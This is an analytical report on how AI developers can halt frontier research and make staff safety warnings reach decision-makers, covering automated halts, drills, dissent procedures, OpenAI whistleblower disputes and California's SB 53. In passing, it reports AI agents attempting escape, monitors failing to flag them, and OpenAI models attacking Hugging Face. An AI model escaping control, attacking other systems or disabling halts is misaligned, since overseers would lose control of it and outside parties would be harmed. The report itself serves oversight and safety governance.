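The new system would save staff very little time if they again took two and a half hours to decide. Its greater benefit may be that monitors can use it without waiting for a person. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes monitors that raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. Even the 15 minutes may be optimistic, because 罗 reports that monitoring had failed to flag some earlier attempts correctly.

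Whether to pause before investigating depends on how often alerts are genuine. Suppose a half-hour pause costs $50,000 in idle computers, and a real escape does $10,000 of harm a minute. Investigating for 30 minutes before pausing costs $300,000 if the alert is genuine and saves $50,000 if it is false, so pausing first is better whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds one in seven. If an escape could do $1 million of harm a minute, that threshold falls to about one in 600. Developers seldom know the harm this precisely, but the comparison suggests they should automate the halt for the most dangerous kinds of alert and let people investigate the rest.

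OpenAI's system also halts research if it breaks, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. This protects against an agent or an impatient engineer disabling it, but a fault could halt all of the company's frontier research at once, and staff would then be under strong pressure to build a way around the system. The system covers frontier research jobs and not public services, which according to 凤凰网 have their own procedures for withdrawing a model. A 35-second halt in the laboratory does not mean that OpenAI could withdraw a faulty chatbot from its users as quickly.

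### What to rehearse

A developer can learn whether a stop would work only by stopping something. The technical part is the easiest to rehearse. Engineers can order halts on real jobs and check that every copy of the model has stopped, since a single missed machine was enough to ruin Knight Capital. They should also switch off the stopping system itself to check whether jobs halt when it fails.

These tests need many repetitions. If a halt works 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. To be equally confident that it fails less than 5% of the time, engineers need 59 successes in a row. Daily automated tests can reach that number in two months, but quarterly exercises would take almost 15 years.

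Rehearsals with people are too rare to give a failure rate, so organisers should use them to find particular weaknesses. The most useful alert to rehearse is an ambiguous one, because everybody knows how to respond to an obvious one. The pressure test at the Macondo well gave an ambiguous result, and a clear failure would probably have stopped the work. The organisers should record when each person learned of the alert, who believed they could order a halt, and how long they waited for somebody else to order it.

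Some exercises should take place at night, without warning, and with the person who usually has the authority to stop work out of reach. The Coast Guard criticised Deepwater Horizon's weekly emergency drills for being held at a predictable time, which let the crew become complacent. A developer that always rehearses on a Wednesday afternoon, with the head of safety in the room, will learn little about how its staff would respond at another time or without that person.

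In some exercises, an executive should argue against the halt to test whether the engineer who ordered it defers. If the executive needlessly delays the halt, or talks the engineer out of one that the rules require, the developer has found a weakness that no technical test would reveal. The engineer should know in advance that some exercises will include objections from above, so that she can treat a real objection as something she has handled before.

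The exercise should continue until somebody decides whether to restart. OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the September incident and planned a fresh run instead. That choice is expensive, and tired people could easily avoid making it. Staff should practise writing down what evidence would justify a restart and who has to accept it. They also need to see how managers treat a colleague whose halt turns out to have been unnecessary. If managers thank her and improve the alert, the next person will probably stop too, but a single sarcastic remark from an executive could make people reluctant to stop, even after a year of exercises.

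## Getting warnings to the people who decide

A person with the power to stop a launch can use it only if she learns that something is wrong. Someone has to notice the danger and report it, a manager has to pass the warning on, a decision-maker has to respond, and somebody has to keep a record. If nobody inside the company acts, an employee may have to take the warning outside.

It helps to find the weakest of these steps first. If a warning must get through five steps, and four work 90% of the time but one works only 20% of the time, about 13% of warnings arrive. Perfecting the other four steps raises that to only 20%, whereas getting the weakest to work 60% of the time raises it to 39%. A better hotline will therefore help little at a developer whose executives ignore emails.

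### Noticing the danger

A team close to a launch may need help thinking of what could go wrong, because people under threat tend to consider fewer possibilities. In a "premortem", a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, team members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each writes down why. A team at an AI developer might imagine that criminals have used its new model to shut down a hospital, list the ways this could have happened, and test the most likely ones.

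In experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it was certain, and it mattered little whether the event was in the past or the future. The experiments did not show that the extra reasons were correct. Klein cited them in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 for a stronger claim than they support, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying reasons for future outcomes.

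In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. Losing confidence is useful only if a team was overconfident in its plan. But a premortem takes about an hour, so this evidence is probably enough to justify doing one.

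A team can also appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever their own view. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

Real disagreement seems to work even better. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had various kinds of devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported a similar difference in 2002, in an experiment with about 200 employees and managers. Groups whose members had disagreed beforehand chose more balanced reading, and appointing a devil's advocate helped less.

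One likely reason is that everybody knows an appointed critic will stop objecting when the meeting ends. But the dissenters in these experiments had no careers at stake. At a developer, the role of devil's advocate may let someone with a real doubt express it safely. Before a release meeting, the chair could ask everyone to write down privately whether they would release the model, then give the most time to those who would wait. If nobody would wait, appointing a devil's advocate is still better than having no critic.

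### Saying it aloud

Crew resource management (CRM) is aviation training that teaches junior crew members to challenge their captains and captains to listen. It grew out of accidents such as United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Junior crew members practise raising a concern in steps. They ask a question, name the danger, propose a specific action and, in an emergency, take over. Captains practise inviting concerns before the flight and responding to each one.

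Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training in 2001. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour as their instructors wanted, but the reviewers could not tell whether flying became safer. Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations in 2008 and similarly found large effects on attitudes and behaviour but too little evidence about safety. Airline accidents are so rare that it would be hard to show that even a very good course reduced them. Robert Helmreich, who helped develop the training, and two colleagues wrote in 1999 that its effects on attitudes faded over time and that a few pilots rejected it outright.

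Deaths are common enough in surgery to give a clearer test. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied US veterans' hospitals that were introducing team training based on CRM. The surgical death rate fell by 18% in the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% in the 34 untrained ones. The trained hospitals began with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups ended at 14. Some of the trained hospitals' improvement may therefore have been unusually high death rates returning to normal.

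Two small experiments suggest that the senior person's behaviour matters more than teaching others to speak up. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop with or without instruction in speaking up. The instruction made no significant difference in a later simulated operation. In 2014 Maria Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had medical students assist a surgeon who had either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. When the surgeon made a staged mistake, 82% of the encouraged students said something, compared with 30% of the others.

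These results come from medical students in a simulation, whose situation is very different from that of researchers on an emergency call. But they suggest that a developer should train its executives first, and that a chief executive who opens a launch review by asking for the best reason to wait may achieve more than a course for engineers. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede, 2009) argues that CRM principles can also make people less rigid under threat, based on a synthesis of theory and earlier results, not a trial of the training.

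### Passing it up and getting an answer

While Columbia was in orbit with a damaged wing, NASA engineer Rodney Rocha drafted an email calling the decision not to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible". In it he quoted the agency's safety posters: "If it's not safe, say so". He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

NASA now has a formal procedure for this situation. An employee who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway, or can file a formal dissent if the matter is important enough for higher management to review. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. They take this document to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

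A middle manager cannot easily soften a warning that the engineer helped write. The procedure also permits engineers like Rocha to go over a manager's head, which removes one of the unspoken rules that keep people quiet. A similar procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds a safeguard by letting the dissenter propose a member of the review panel.

There is less evidence that dissent procedures change decisions. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts. Boeing thought the thrusters were safe, but NASA's engineers were not satisfied that they were. Bill Nelson, NASA's administrator, said that the agency had lost two shuttles partly because people could not bring information forward. The empty capsule landed safely that September, so the astronauts would probably have survived, but NASA had required those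 who wanted to fly them to show that it was safe. This is one case, and NASA's memory of those losses may have mattered more than its dissent procedure.

An AI developer would need a fast way to handle safety objections in a crisis. An engineer could send a one-page objection to a named director and get a written answer before the launch goes ahead. If nobody answers, the launch should wait, since otherwise an executive could override the objection by ignoring it. Some objections will be weak, but a page takes little time to read. The chair of a launch meeting should also ask each person by name for a yes or no, because people can easily stay silent when a question goes to the whole group, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch.

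### Warnings at OpenAI

Until 2024, OpenAI's contracts discouraged former employees from warning anyone, because people who left could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

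That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They wanted developers to stop enforcing such promises, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline".

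According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had received an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board after a major security incident. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

In 2026, months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. New York Times reporters saw the messages, and Business Standard carried their investigation as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no extra security measures followed. According to a summary of the Times article, OpenAI has since said that it is committed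 to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report.

These employees noticed the problem, spoke up and reached the right people, so a hotline or assertiveness training would not have helped them much. They needed an answer about whether the monitoring was good enough, but the executives reportedly replied about the release date instead. A rule requiring a technical answer would have made it clear that the concern had not been addressed, and a right of appeal would have put it before someone who was not responsible for the schedule.

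The exchange took place before the crisis, so it is evidence about everyday schedule pressure. It also seems to fit a longer history. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) summarises a Reuters report in which five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They also said OpenAI did not regularly review the security of the environments where it tested models. OpenAI told Reuters its internal tools now receive regular reviews.

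It is less clear whether heeding the emails would have prevented the attack. An alert reached OpenAI in June but the evaluation continued, so monitoring without a duty to stop might have changed little. The account also comes from the people whose warning failed, and the executives may have had reasons that are not in the published extracts.

### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They probably lost their jobs between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October, just as OpenAI was ending its second pause and the newspapers were reporting the ignored emails. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the departures on 1 October, and a letter the three published on 8 October put their dismissal in the previous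 week. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives a later date because it covers a second statement, on 9 October, in which OpenAI defended the dismissals.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the fired employees had mishandled sensitive information. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not published the details.

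The three give different accounts of what they were told:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job."
- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. He says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
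- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported this within minutes.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that nobody had written settled rules for the Hugging Face investigation and the company was developing its policies "in real time". They also deny giving a reporter information about OpenAI's Astra model.

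Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and may have legal reasons to say little about it. But the two sides may also be describing the same conduct. The rule was unclear, so if Korbak shared with METR what he thought the investigation required, OpenAI could consider that a breach while he considered it part of his job.

The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI was right to make them. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell what is still allowed, so the cautious ones will say less to everyone. Korbak and colleagues fear this, and write that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak. Korbak and colleagues are not neutral, though, and their letter gives no count of staff who have gone quiet. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with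 METR, but METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November.

Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier disputed dismissal, in January of the same year, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this.

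A developer could make its good faith easier to check. Before any investigation starts, it could write down what staff may tell an outside evaluator. It could also give dismissed employees the reasons in writing. If an employee facing dismissal raised a safety concern in the previous year, a director who was not involved in the dispute could review the evidence before the dismissal takes effect. The company could still suspend the employee's access to secrets immediately.

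### What developers' policies promise

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute assessed seven AI developers and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers staff to that policy if they think the company is breaking the framework or carrying it out badly, and commits the company to investigating their reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 promised staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic also promised that its contracts would not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The reporting channel has a weakness in a crisis, because the officer who receives the reports also shares launch decisions with the chief executive. An engineer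 who thinks both of them are rushing a launch would want to go straight to a board member.

Google relies on a company-wide code of conduct, which bans retaliation and lets staff report problems anonymously. xAI wrote in its August 2025 risk framework that its employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. These protections do not specify who inside the company must respond to a warning.

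Few developers have an independent person to receive a warning. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

It is impossible to tell from a written policy whether people trust it or whether managers respond. OpenAI had a hotline well before executives gave two employees an answer about the release schedule. Anonymity can also be weaker than it sounds. If only four people know about a test result, the manager may be able to guess which of them reported it. A developer could publish how many reports it received each year, how long it took to answer them and how many changed a decision, without revealing what they were about.

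### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds the most specific whistleblower protection for AI staff in the United States. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law treats employees differently depending on their work.

| Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similar colleague able to investigate |
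| All other employees | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate |
| Contractors and outside evaluators | Nothing under SB 53 | – |

It is unclear how many people belong in the first row, because the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that earlier drafts of the bill were broader and that the final text leaves out many roles.

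The danger also has to be very large. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, or certain kinds of behaviour by a model acting without human control. An employee who warned that badly monitored agents might break into another company could struggle to show that the damage would reach $1 billion. She would be safer reporting that her employer had violated its published safety framework, because that breaks the law whatever the damage.

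The list of protected disclosures does not include talking to a journalist or to METR. The law therefore probably would not have protected what Korbak told METR, though it could protect a warning he gave to a manager. Whether an employee can share company secrets with an evaluator may still depend on the developer's own rules, which is another reason to write them clearly.

If SB 53 covers an employee's disclosure and she shows that it probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway (text at FindLaw). A court deciding whether to block a dismissal temporarily must also consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, as LawAI notes, so a lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

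Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported at least monthly, and share reports with officers and directors each quarter. These deadlines may be enough for a slow problem, but if an engineer reports on Monday that Friday's launch is unsafe, the company can meet them all after the model is released. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a large developer from public information, although others may have qualified since.

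Much depends on what the authorities do with a report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no legal violation. Ganz and Koch are more hopeful in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. They report that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert, and cite research in which companies improved their internal policies when regulators took whistleblowers seriously.

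No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Existing laws cover reports of particular offences, such as misleading investors, but a dangerous model may not involve any of them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, with no 50-casualty threshold. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a version that also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August. The group campaigns for such laws and thinks even these proposals have significant gaps.

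European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public about an imminent danger. But it applies to breaches of EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco would need legal advice before relying on it.

### An audit after a crisis

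An auditor or a director can check within a few weeks of a crisis whether warnings reached the people who decided. The useful records go beyond the hotline's log, because most people first mention a worry in a chat message or a meeting. The auditor should ask for:

- every safety concern that staff raised about the decision in the month before it, with the time of the first mention, the time of the first real answer, and the answer itself;
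- the same information for a similar decision in a calm month;
- the reports that went to directors, and the dates on which they received them;
- a list of everyone who resigned, was dismissed or was moved in the following six months, marked to show who had raised concerns;
- all exit agreements from that period, and the rules on talking to outside evaluators;
- a count of contacts between safety staff and those evaluators before and after any disputed dismissal.

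If people who raised concerns left at a higher rate than their colleagues, the auditor should read the files of those who left before concluding that the company retaliated. Suppose 200 people worked on a launch and 20 of them raised concerns. Three of those 20 later left (15%), compared with nine of the other 180 (5%). At the 5% rate, one of the 20 would have left, and the two extra departures could easily be due to chance or frustration.

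Interviews can uncover concerns that nobody wrote down. The auditor should choose people at random and include contractors, junior staff and the team leads who report other people's bad news. If one person in ten withheld a concern and all of them would admit it when asked, 30 interviews have a 96% chance of finding at least one such person. If only half of them would admit it, the chance falls to 79%.

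Staff can answer these questions without accusing anybody:

- What did you know before the decision that you think the deciders did not?
- If you had found a serious fault that night, whom would you have told, and how soon would you have expected an answer?
- What would you have needed to show to get the decision delayed?
- Have you become more careful about what you write or whom you talk to since the crisis, and what prompted that?

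Executives need different questions. The auditor can ask each of them to name a warning they rejected, explain why they rejected it, and say what evidence would have changed their mind. If an executive cannot remember any warnings, messages from the month before the launch will usually show whether the launch was unusually safe or the executive did not hear the warnings.
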